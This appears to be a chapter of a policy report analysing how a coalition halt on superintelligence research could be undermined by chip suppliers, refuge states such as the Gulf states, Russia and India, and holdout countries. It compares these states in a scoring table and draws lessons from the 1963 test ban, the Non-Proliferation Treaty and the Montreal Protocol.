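### Suppliers that could break an embargo on China

South Korea could help China fastest, because a shortage of memory currently limits Huawei's chip production. In the month before the last US controls on memory took effect, Samsung rushed Chinese buyers enough of it for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, counting each Huawei 910C as about 0.8 of an H100. That is nearly five times the number needed to repeat Grok 4's training run. If Seoul refused to enforce a memory ban for even a few months, China could gain enough memory to supply a large project for years.

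As in that episode, Korean companies tend to sell as much as they can before American controls take effect, then obey them. The US rule limits Seoul's freedom to refuse because it covers memory made abroad with American technology. But Beijing could threaten to close the big memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix have in China.

The Netherlands would matter more in a long halt. It has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. It began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in 2023 and for some older ones in 2024. ASML kept selling China other machines, and Chinese customers bought more than a third of its systems by value in 2024. Chinese toolmakers are much better at etching and coating wafers than at lithography, so Dutch machines and servicing would fill the gap China finds hardest to fill itself. Washington could block some of this trade, because ASML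 makes many of its light sources in California.

Japan has also loosely followed the United States. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without naming China. Nikon is the only established alternative to ASML for immersion machines, and Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to transfer the pattern onto the wafer. Photoresist spoils within months, so China cannot stockpile it for long. A Japanese ban on photoresist exports could slow existing Chinese production lines within a year, much sooner than a ban on new machines would. If Japan refused to impose one, those lines would keep running.

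By the earlier estimates, a complete embargo on tools and memory would delay China one to six years longer than an embargo that lets its factories expand. The coalition could lose most of that extra time if the Netherlands or Japan refused to take part. All three suppliers have so far accepted controls that cost them sales, but usually later and in narrower form than Washington wanted. As of 2025, for example, Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China that Americans could not.

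China can punish US allies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order within weeks. Under a halt, the Netherlands would have to resist much stronger pressure for decades.

### A refuge for companies and researchers

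If the United States and its allies stopped frontier research, some companies and researchers might look for a country that still allowed it. Leahy and Alfour named the UAE as a possible destination. DeepSeek's papers suggest that a few hundred people are enough for a near-frontier project, and a group that size could move in a week. They could also bring an existing model on a few disks and start where frontier research had stopped, without the months of catching up that a Chinese project would need.

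US law is poorly prepared for a halt, which would need some control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models. The AI Diffusion Rule included such a control, but Holland & Knight reports that the November rule formally repealed it along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The repeal changed little in practice because the Diffusion Rule was not being enforced.

Developers who moved abroad to escape the halt could not easily bring 145,000 chips, so they would need a host that already had them. The UAE and Qatar are the obvious candidates because they have money, cheap energy and state-backed companies with growing stocks of chips. The Emirati fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it knows the people who might want to move. Europe has more chips, but a French or German government would have to defend the project to voters and to neighbours observing the halt.

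A coalition could stop a refuge fairly easily in its first years. The draft treaties' ban on assisting forbidden research abroad would deter many researchers, since few would want to risk prison or never going home. US companies could disable the chips they operate there, the coalition could cut off replacements, and Washington could threaten to withdraw its air defences. Existing chip deals show how to attach conditions. The US approvals for G42 and Humain require "rigorous security and reporting", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that US officials, in talks on new export rules, have considered on-site inspections for medium-sized clusters and government-to-government assurances for any with 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

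Open defiance is therefore less likely than a bargain. A host country that mattered to the US for its bases, oil or investments could ask for an exemption for "national" AI research, then let that research expand. Scher and colleagues' draft allows exceptions for particular uses, and a coalition already struggling to contain China might grant one to avoid losing an ally.

China could also protect the refuge. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and its ambassador in Washington said in May, "We are not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Abu Dhabi would have less reason to keep that promise if the American chips stopped coming. Huawei has few chips to spare for now, but it could sell more if it made a million H100-equivalents a year from 2028, as Epoch AI forecasts. If one Gulf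 state bought a tenth of them each year and the chips lasted five years, it could eventually maintain a stock of 500,000 without American supplies. That is more than three times what it would need to repeat Grok 4's run. Chinese companies might even prefer to rent those machines back, as they rent Nvidia's today.

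## Russia, India and sanctioned states as possible holdouts

The Gulf states can pay for chips but depend on American protection. Russia can defy almost any government, but it has few AI chips and no way to make good ones. India has more hardware than Russia and much more room to grow. All of these countries start from a low base. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The computing power used to train frontier models is even more concentrated, and Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

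### Russia's chips and data centres

Before 2022, suppliers would deliver and install 10,000 Nvidia chips for any Russian company with the budget, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025). The United States and its allies banned sales of AI chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine. A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, carried in Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, found that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of them, up from 22% in 2021.

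Nobody has published a reliable count of Russia's stock of AI chips. By one insider's unverified estimate, Sber, the state-owned bank that leads Russia's AI effort, acquired about 9,000 between the invasion of Ukraine and early 2025. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia. At the usual eight chips per server, that would also be nearly 9,000 chips, and some may be the same ones. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), which lists large Nvidia clusters around the world, has no Russian entry, but owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to disclose them.

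The machines Russia advertises are small. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* reported that Moscow State University's system has around 100 accelerators. HSE University plans to open a cluster by the end of 2026 that would perform 360 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, roughly the equivalent of 90 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* described an older plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each. If Russia managed to buy all of those chips, it would have about enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

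Sber's 9,000 chips, if they were all H100s, could perform about 3×10²⁵ FLOP in that time. This is a sixteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4 but about ten times that used to train DeepSeek V3. So Russia could easily exceed the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and it could probably train a respectable model if it had the people.

### Russian models on Chinese foundations

Sber's flagship model is GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, and the internet company Yandex has YandexGPT Pro 5.1. In Yandex's own tests, its model matched leading commercial ones on more than 60% of tasks specific to Russian, according to Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026). Sber's chief executive, German Gref, claimed in November that a new GigaChat was approaching DeepSeek. But in late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on an independent leaderboard where users compare answers in Russian, the one language in which Russian developers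 should have an advantage.

Customers' choices seem to match the leaderboard. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the text on the company's platform for businesses in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen handled 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open OpenAI model 7.5%.

Some Russian models are modified Chinese ones. *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, published by the Russia Program, gives the example of T-Bank, which built one family of models on Qwen 2.5 and its successor on Qwen 3. T-Bank says this saves up to 90% of the cost of starting from scratch. Yandex and Sber have reportedly built some products the same way. The Russia Program concludes that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch, which is too strong if Sber has anything like 9,000 modern chips. The saving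 is enough to explain why they build on Chinese models. But doing so gives Russian developers little practice at the work a frontier project would require, and it ties their progress to whatever Chinese companies choose to publish.

### Chip factories, researchers and Chinese help

Russian factories can mass-produce chips only at 90 to 180 nanometres, according to Huxiu. TSMC used to make Russia's best processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but stopped deliveries in 2022, stranding more than 300,000 Baikal processors in Taiwan. Russian chipmakers hope to reach 28 nanometres by 2030, a level TSMC reached in 2011. In January Sber paid $356 million for 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei spent about 20 times that amount on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

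Gateway House, an Indian think tank, argues that sanctions have made Russia more self-reliant, and cites the country's language models and a neuromorphic chip, which imitates nerve cells. But nobody trains frontier models on neuromorphic chips, and the language models run on foreign hardware.

Russia has also lost many of the people it would need. Officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, told the Journal that 70% to 80% of the country's most talented AI workers had gone. Her figure is an emigrant's guess, but the success of Russians abroad supports her broader point that much of the talent has left. Yandex's founder set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and one of its supercomputers ranked 15th in the world in June, according to TOP500's *ISEG2*. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia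 Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and courts for driving such companies out, a problem more chips would not fix.

The government is trying to train replacements. Putin has created a presidential commission on AI, and Moscow State University opened an AI faculty with places for 72 students in its first year. Ostrovsky (2026) judges in *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem* that these efforts do little about the hardware shortage.

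China is the obvious source of help for Russia, but it has been cautious. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered his government and Sber to work with China on AI research. In May 2026 Gref said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) noted that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were also rushing to order Huawei's chips. Chinese contract manufacturers have refused to make Russian-designed processors for fear of American sanctions. A halt without China might change their minds, because a coalition that had already completely embargoed SMIC would have little left to threaten it with. SMIC would still have to take capacity from Chinese customers to make chips for Russia.

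### Why Russia could resist pressure

Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States and can veto UN sanctions. It has been under heavy Western sanctions since 2022, so the coalition could add few further economic penalties. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that Putin told an AI conference in November that Russia must avoid a situation in which someone "presses a button" and everything stops. He was talking about foreign suppliers, but he would presumably object just as strongly to the shutdown switches that Scher and colleagues suggest for registered clusters.

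Nuclear weapons have not protected Russia's data centres, however. This autumn Ukrainian drones damaged three belonging to Yandex and hit another that Sber was building, according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна*, which retells a New York Times report. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Unlike a wargame, this is evidence from real events that a nuclear power may tolerate conventional attacks on its computing. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia and had less to lose than a coalition that would be starting a war. The Kremlin also had no reason to see these buildings as essential to its survival, whereas it might see a superintelligence project that way. Putin has since approved a plan for data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, and officials are considering old mines and quarries as shelter.

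At the same conference, Putin complained about the rising cost of the most advanced models and warned that banks might lose money on them. Russia's leaders want AI that foreigners cannot switch off, and they could have that without racing to build superintelligence. For now, Russia could refuse to join a halt with few consequences, but it could not make the halt fail by itself.

### India's present capacity

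The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion), had made more than 45,000 AI chips available to Indian users by June, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. If all of them were H100s, they would be almost a third of what is needed to repeat Grok 4's training run. The programme's head had expected about 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. He said in The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* that private companies buy the chips and the government subsidises their use. The government therefore does not own a national cluster that it could turn over to one project.

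The subsidised work so far is modest. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that officials had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August. If the chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, all the projects together would use about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, or a thirty-seventh of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Private data centres could add much more. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, runs 8,192 H100s and has announced a cluster of 20,736 newer Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 52,000 H100s. State of AI Report found no confirmation that the cluster had opened in August as planned. An earlier Yotta order for about 10,000 chips is also unconfirmed, so the company's announcements warrant some caution. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, predicted more than $200 billion of AI investment within two years, of which investors had committed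 about $90 billion (Forbes India, *India to add 20,000 GPUs, AI investments may cross $200 billion*, 2026). A tenth of that $200 billion would buy 640,000 H100s at the 2025 price.

India's government is backing 20 domestic models. The largest of three it unveiled in November, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP, or less if only some of the parameters process each token. An Indian start-up has therefore already trained a model with roughly as much compute as the draft treaty's cap allows. Another company trained the two smaller models, Dhīr 2B and 5B, on Google's chips in Google's cloud.

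India cannot yet make AI processors. The government has approved 12 chip projects, including a factory that Tata is building in Gujarat to process 50,000 wafers a month at 110 to 28 nanometres, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. Tata's factory could make chips for cars and appliances, but its technology is several generations behind SMIC's. India has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains, and could lose that cooperation if it defied an embargo.

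India's greatest asset is its engineers. It is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. But much of its best talent has left. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the eight people who wrote the Google paper that introduced the Transformer, took their first degrees in India and then moved to the United States. Some people like them might return after a halt, especially if India allowed the research that America had banned. They would have a large domestic market and thousands of capable colleagues, but too few chips, at least at first.

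### Treaties that India thinks unequal

India would be more likely than most democracies to refuse a halt on principle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. India called this discriminatory and never signed. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in 1998, and it also refused the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The United States imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 the countries that supply nuclear technology agreed to sell India civilian reactors and fuel, even though it still hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Indian government could reasonably conclude that other countries would make an exception for it if it held out long enough.

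India accepts arms treaties that set the same rules for everyone, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which it destroyed its declared stockpile. Scher and colleagues' caps would apply equally to all, but India would probably see their two-member Executive Council as another hierarchy. Yudkowsky and Soares's council would not guarantee India a seat either. Offering India a permanent seat would be easier than trying to coerce it.

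Coercing India would be difficult, though not hopeless. It has nuclear weapons and a huge market, and Washington values it as a counterweight to China. But India depends on imported chips and American cloud companies. The coalition could stop India from adding hardware, but probably couldn't make it surrender the chips it has.

### Iran, North Korea and Pakistan

Russia, India and the sanctioned states could hide a small AI project but could not build a large one. Reaching the draft treaty's cap on training compute in 100 days would take 290 H100s, which would draw about 400 kilowatts, as much as a few hundred American homes. A military base or a university could supply that without attracting attention. Repeating Grok 4's training run would take about 200 megawatts and a supply of chips that none of these states has.

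Iran has capable engineers, but according to Kiselev, members of its elite seized the most successful technology companies of the 2010s, and many founders gave up. The United States and Israel have also shown that they are willing to bomb its most sensitive facilities. North Korea has nuclear weapons, which make it harder to attack, and it has money. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025, enough to buy 48,000 H100s if it could find a seller. Its hackers might also steal an advanced model, which would spare the country most of the training.

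Pakistan has nuclear weapons, close ties to China and easier access to technology. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the November rule's full list of restricted countries, and neither Pakistan nor India is on it. In 2025 Pakistan set aside 2,000 megawatts for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. It has few developers who could use that much power for a frontier project, so it is more plausible as a host for someone else's project.

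### Hosting other people's projects

A weak holdout could offer land, electricity and legal protection to a developer with its own chips. Russia is already looking for Chinese customers. *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* (Aris, 2026) reports that a crackdown on illegal cryptocurrency mining freed 1.5 to 2 gigawatts in Siberia and the Far East, and that Alibaba and Tencent are exploring Russian cloud facilities. Running a 10-megawatt server farm costs about $475,000 a month there, compared with more than $1.1 million in Shanghai. If Chinese chips need 4.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the freed power could run 360,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents.

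But China is short of chips rather than electricity, so moving chips to Siberia would add little to a Chinese project while China stayed outside the halt. Siberia would matter much more if China joined and a Chinese company wanted to continue beyond the inspectors' reach. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's investment envoy, claims that Americans are also interested in joint data centres, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. His job is to attract investors, though, and an American company that went to Russia today would face sanctions at home.

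India would suit a private developer better because the chips and engineers are already there. Providers in the IndiaAI Mission are likely to offer computing power to global firms, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The November rule would not stop an American or European company from training its own models there, because it depends on who the customer is, regardless of how powerful the model is. India could host an exiled project within the first year of a halt. Russia probably could not host a large one until around 2028, when Huawei might have chips to spare.

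### Obtaining chips and models for others

India could also become a route for smuggling. The Dell servers that reached Russia show that Indian traders can divert AI hardware, and a country that imports hundreds of thousands of chips can lose some without anyone noticing. The quantities are currently too small to affect China much. Sending China every chip in the IndiaAI Mission would add about 2% to its stock of 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A few thousand chips would matter more to a small state. Diversion could begin within months of a halt, but it would matter to China only if India's imports grew at least tenfold.

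Models are easier to move across borders than chips. Russia passed a law that puts domestic models under state control and now wants to sell the same approach to other governments, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). A Russian company could host copies of Chinese open-weight models for countries whose access the coalition had blocked, or keep distributing them after China stopped. This could happen on the first day of a halt. It would spread existing capabilities widely but would not create more advanced ones, so most of the danger would still come from whoever trained the next frontier model.

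### Growing dangerous over decades

The longer a halt lasts, the less it matters that these countries have few chips. The table shows estimates of when a 100-day run could match Grok 4's training, and when it could match a run 100 times larger, which might or might not be dangerous. The estimates use the time model for a constant stock of H100s.

| Chips kept running | Example | Matches Grok 4's run after | Matches 100 times that after |
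|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | Hidden project at the treaty cap | 6–15 years | 10–27 years |
| 9,000 | Sber's reported purchases | 3–7 years | 7–18 years |
| 45,000 | IndiaAI Mission | 1–3 years | 5–14 years |

The shorter times assume that methods improve threefold a year, and the longer ones assume 1.5-fold improvement. Like the Gulf states, these countries could not sustain either rate without discoveries published elsewhere, most likely in China.

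They would also have to replace worn-out chips. If chips last five years, keeping 45,000 running takes 9,000 new ones a year, and an effective embargo could block that supply. Without replacements, Sber's chips would at best roughly match Grok 4's training run after about four years and then decline. But a hidden project with 290 chips needs only 58 replacements a year, or about seven servers. Smugglers could supply that many indefinitely, so an embargo would be least effective against the projects that are hardest to find. If methods kept improving, such projects could become a serious threat in the second or third decade of a halt, whether or not China had signed.

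### Comparing the possible holdouts

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 means the country has enough for a project on the scale of Grok 4 without foreign help, a 2 means it has part of what it needs, and a 0 means it has almost nothing. For resistance, a 4 means it could endure years of sanctions and deter a military attack. Adding the scores together would be misleading, because a high score on one measure doesn't make up for a low score on another. For example, Russia's nuclear weapons don't help it train a model, and the Gulf states need American air defence despite their wealth.

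Compute includes chips due by the end of 2026. The figures for South Korea and Japan cover the main clusters that State of AI Report lists as running, with each Blackwell chip treated as 2.5 H100s. The last column lists the changes most likely to alter a score by 2030 if no halt begins before then.

| State | Models | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Domestic chips | Talent | State projects | Resistance | By 2030 |
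|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4: most tests put it 4–8 months behind the US | 4: about 2.3 million | 3: makes processors, but little advanced memory | 4: about half of researchers at a top conference began there | 3: large chip funds, no confirmed superintelligence project | 4: nuclear weapons, veto, rare earths | Chips rise to 4 if it masters memory and replaces foreign tools |
| Russia | 1: weak rankings, some models built on Qwen | 1: perhaps 9,000 at Sber | 0: 90 nm at best | 2: strong mathematics, but many of the best have left | 2: presidential commission and Sber | 4: nuclear weapons, veto, already under sanctions | Compute rises to 2 or 3 if Huawei sells to it; resistance falls to 3 if China joins a halt |
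| India | 1: largest new state-backed model is near the treaty cap | 2: about 45,000, mostly private | 0: first large factory will stop at 28 nm | 2: many engineers, few with frontier experience | 2: subsidies, no single large project | 3: nuclear weapons and a big market, but imported chips | Compute rises to 3 or 4 if the promised investment arrives |
| Gulf states | 1: small models, some built on Qwen | 3: over 200,000 due, shared with US partners | 0: none | 1: depends on recruits from abroad | 3: well-funded state companies | 1: needs US protection | Compute rises to 4 if Washington keeps approving exports |
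| Europe | 2: Mistral trains its own, far below Grok 4's scale | 3: about 250,000 outside the largest US firms, in many countries | 2: makes lithography machines, not leading AI chips | 3: deep research base | 2: public supercomputers | 2: two nuclear powers, but imported chips | Compute rises to 4 if France builds what forecasters expect |
| South Korea | 2: nine notable models in 2025 | 2: about 37,000 | 3: makes processors and memory with foreign tools | 3: experienced model and chip engineers | 3: national programme with up to 50,000 chips for the government | 1: relies on US troops | Compute rises to 3 if all 260,000 planned chips arrive |
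| Japan | 1: no developer near the frontier | 2: about 23,000 | 2: strong in tools and materials | 2: stronger in chipmaking than in AI models | 2: state-backed chipmaker Rapidus | 1: relies on US protection | Chips rise to 3 if Rapidus reaches mass production |

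## Treaties that began without China or another major state

Countries that want a halt could start without China and try to bring it in later. Other treaties have started this way, with mixed results. China never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. But it joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, less than four years after the treaty was agreed in 1987.

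### The test ban and China's bomb

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy had told his advisers that January that the main purpose of the talks was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a history based on declassified documents. China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

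France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Radioactive fallout still declined sharply, because it depended on the total number of tests and the countries responsible for most of it had stopped. The treaty failed to stop China from building a bomb, since that depended on China alone.

Kennedy's officials considered using force. The president wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a similar suggestion by William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, that somebody might bomb them by "accident". In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from sabotage and blockade to a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought overt force was unrealistic,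 but that Soviet help might determine whether it led to a wider war or a quick Chinese retreat.

In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He would not isolate Beijing while France was also refusing the test ban, and he said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Yet Hughes (1963), the State Department's intelligence chief, judged in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that Soviet leaders were clearly against a Chinese bomb. Khrushchev shared Washington's aim but could hardly plot with it against another communist government.

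American officials then considered acting against China's nuclear program without Moscow. Taiwan offered commandos, but Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the sites without being shot down. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished a study of the options. He warned that the United States might not know where all the facilities were, that China might attack Taiwan or American bases in return, and that bombing would delay the program by only four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground. He had also concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, so the threat did not justify the risk.

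On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test happen unless fighting broke out with China for some other reason, and Johnson agreed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk already considered the test inevitable, according to CIA director John McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). Ten days later the Soviet ambassador turned down a last American approach. Burr and Richelson think that the coming presidential election and Johnson's wish to avoid a war with China also influenced the decision.

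American intelligence about the programme was poor. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and watched a plant at Baotou that they mistook for a plutonium reactor. China used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, where analysts thought the plant was behind schedule. In August the CIA predicted no test before 1965, and the day before the explosion it expected one within six to eight months. A coalition that watched China's largest data centres could make a similar mistake if the important advance came from a better method that used fewer chips.

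Robert Johnson's argument that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb would not persuade a government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone. But his other objections would still apply, and China could now retaliate against American cities, which it could not do in 1964.

### Nonproliferation without China and France

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. China and France, which both had the bomb, stayed out until 1992.

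The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved a good deal before China and France joined in 1992. West Germany, Japan and Sweden, all of which could have built nuclear weapons, joined in the 1970s. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By 1992 only nine countries had ever built a bomb, and one of them, South Africa, had dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty. American security guarantees probably also persuaded some countries not to build weapons.

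While China was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons and, by most accounts, supplied a bomb design. If China stayed outside a halt on superintelligence, it could help other holdouts more easily, by publishing its models.

When China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it gave up very little. It had first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it could keep its weapons. A halt cannot wait for a holdout to build superintelligence and then admit it on the same terms. It would have to bring China in beforehand, asking it to give up something it did not yet have but might badly want.

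### How the ozone treaty brought in China and India

The Montreal Protocol originally required its members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. These chemicals, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. China and India used few CFCs per person, but both expected to make many more refrigerators.

The economist Scott Barrett explains how the treaty attracted members in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Each country would benefit from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it joined, so it had a reason to let others bear the cost. Three features of the treaty changed this calculation:

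- Members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers.
- The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, and those countries had to account for two-thirds of the CFCs used in 1986. Early members knew that they would not be acting alone, and non-members faced a large closed market from the start.
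- Rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years, and promised to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined.

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both waited until the trade limits and the fund were in place, so the dates do not show which mattered more. By 2006 the fund had raised $1.6 billion.

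A threat to restrict trade works only if the restrictions would hurt and the countries making the threat would carry it out. Barrett argues that ozone treaty members had good reason to carry out theirs, because CFC factories would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. He contrasts this with the Atlantic tuna treaty, whose members also restricted trade with countries that overfished. That treaty had only about 35 members, so a country with a large home market or customers elsewhere could ignore the restrictions.

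### Total effort and the weakest link

Barrett classifies public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Protecting the ozone layer depends on total effort, since a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the disease can spread again from any country where it survives.

Partial effort is still worthwhile when the result depends on countries' combined effort. Barrett cites American government estimates from 1988 of the effects if the United States alone had made the ozone treaty's cuts. The world would have lost 10.3% of its ozone by 2050, compared with 15.7% if nobody had acted. By 2100 the losses would have been almost the same, at 49% and 50%. Even so, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent, because each year with more ozone prevents some cancers.

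A halt on superintelligence resembles disease eradication in that one successful project would defeat it, no matter how many countries had stopped. Unlike eradication, a halt depends only on the few countries that could build a superintelligence. Failure would also be worse. Health workers can try again the following year if a disease survives in one country, but nobody would get a second attempt at preventing superintelligence if the proposers of a halt are right.

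The last country to join a halt would also have different incentives from the last country to eliminate smallpox. Once every other country was free of smallpox, the last infected country could end the disease by eliminating it at home, and then nobody would need to pay for vaccination again. The last country outside a halt would have no competitors, so its leaders would have more reason than before to build a superintelligence, unless they expected it to kill them.

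Barrett doubts that treaties are the right tool for weakest-link problems, because everyone has to take part. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to the supply of these goods creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country does best by doing what the others do. Trade penalties therefore work well once most countries have joined and poorly before that.

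### What late joining costs

If a country joined the ozone treaty a year late, the atmosphere received one more year of its emissions, and other countries could partly make up for this by cutting their own faster. With a halt, a delay gives the holdout another year in which it might succeed. If its chance of building a superintelligence is *h* in each year, and it joins after *T* years, then

chance that the halt fails first = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

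The table applies this to the time China took to join the Montreal Protocol, rounded up to four years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Yearly chance that the holdout succeeds | Joins after 4 years | Joins after 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 36% |
| 5% | 19% | 68% |
| 10% | 34% | 90% |

The chance of a holdout reaching the dangerous level in a given year would be close to zero while it was far from that level, and would rise as its methods and chip supply improved. A coalition could start fairly safely without China if China had a long way to go, but would soon need it to join. Nobody knows how far China has to go, so it is hard to set a deadline for joining.

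### What would carry over to AI

The coalition would have a strong reason to enforce trade limits on chips and chipmaking tools, because those limits would directly slow the project it feared. But China already faces many of them, so the extra penalty for staying outside a halt would be smaller than the penalty for staying outside the ozone treaty. Wider trade restrictions would hurt China more, but they would also hurt the members, who might drop them. China also resembles the countries that could ignore the tuna treaty, since it has a huge home market and could trade with other holdouts.

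The ozone treaty also allowed for limits on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on goods designed with forbidden models. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell by inspecting a car whether its designers used a forbidden model.

A halt treaty with the ozone treaty's entry rule could take effect without China but not without the United States. The United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10%, so the United States and ten small countries could meet a threshold of 11 countries with two-thirds of that computing power. To make China's signature necessary, the drafters would have to set the threshold above about 90% or name China as a required party.

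The ozone fund's payments would be harder to copy. They paid for factories to switch to chemicals that did the same job, and engineers could estimate the cost. Nobody sells a safe substitute for superintelligence, and a government that expected superintelligence to let it dominate the world would not give it up for a few billion dollars. By 2006 the ozone fund had raised $1.6 billion for all poorer members, about a thirtieth of what China put into its third chip fund in 2024.

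Access to benefits looks more promising, because China is short of advanced chips. MIRI's plan offers members supervised access to computing power. The coalition could promise China a fixed amount, available as soon as it joined, much as the ozone fund increased its budget for China and India. The coalition should settle the financing before the halt begins. When smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa, voluntary contributions to finish eradicating it trickled in, even though Barrett puts the benefits of eradication at 459 times the cost of the international aid.

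The biggest difference is how long a halt could wait for China to join. On the earlier estimates for export controls, China would reach the dangerous level two and a half to six years after a halt began if the coalition only denied it chips, or three to 12 years under a complete embargo. If China took almost four years to join, as it did with the ozone treaty, it would be in time in the slower cases but too late in the fastest ones. If it took as long as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would be far too late.

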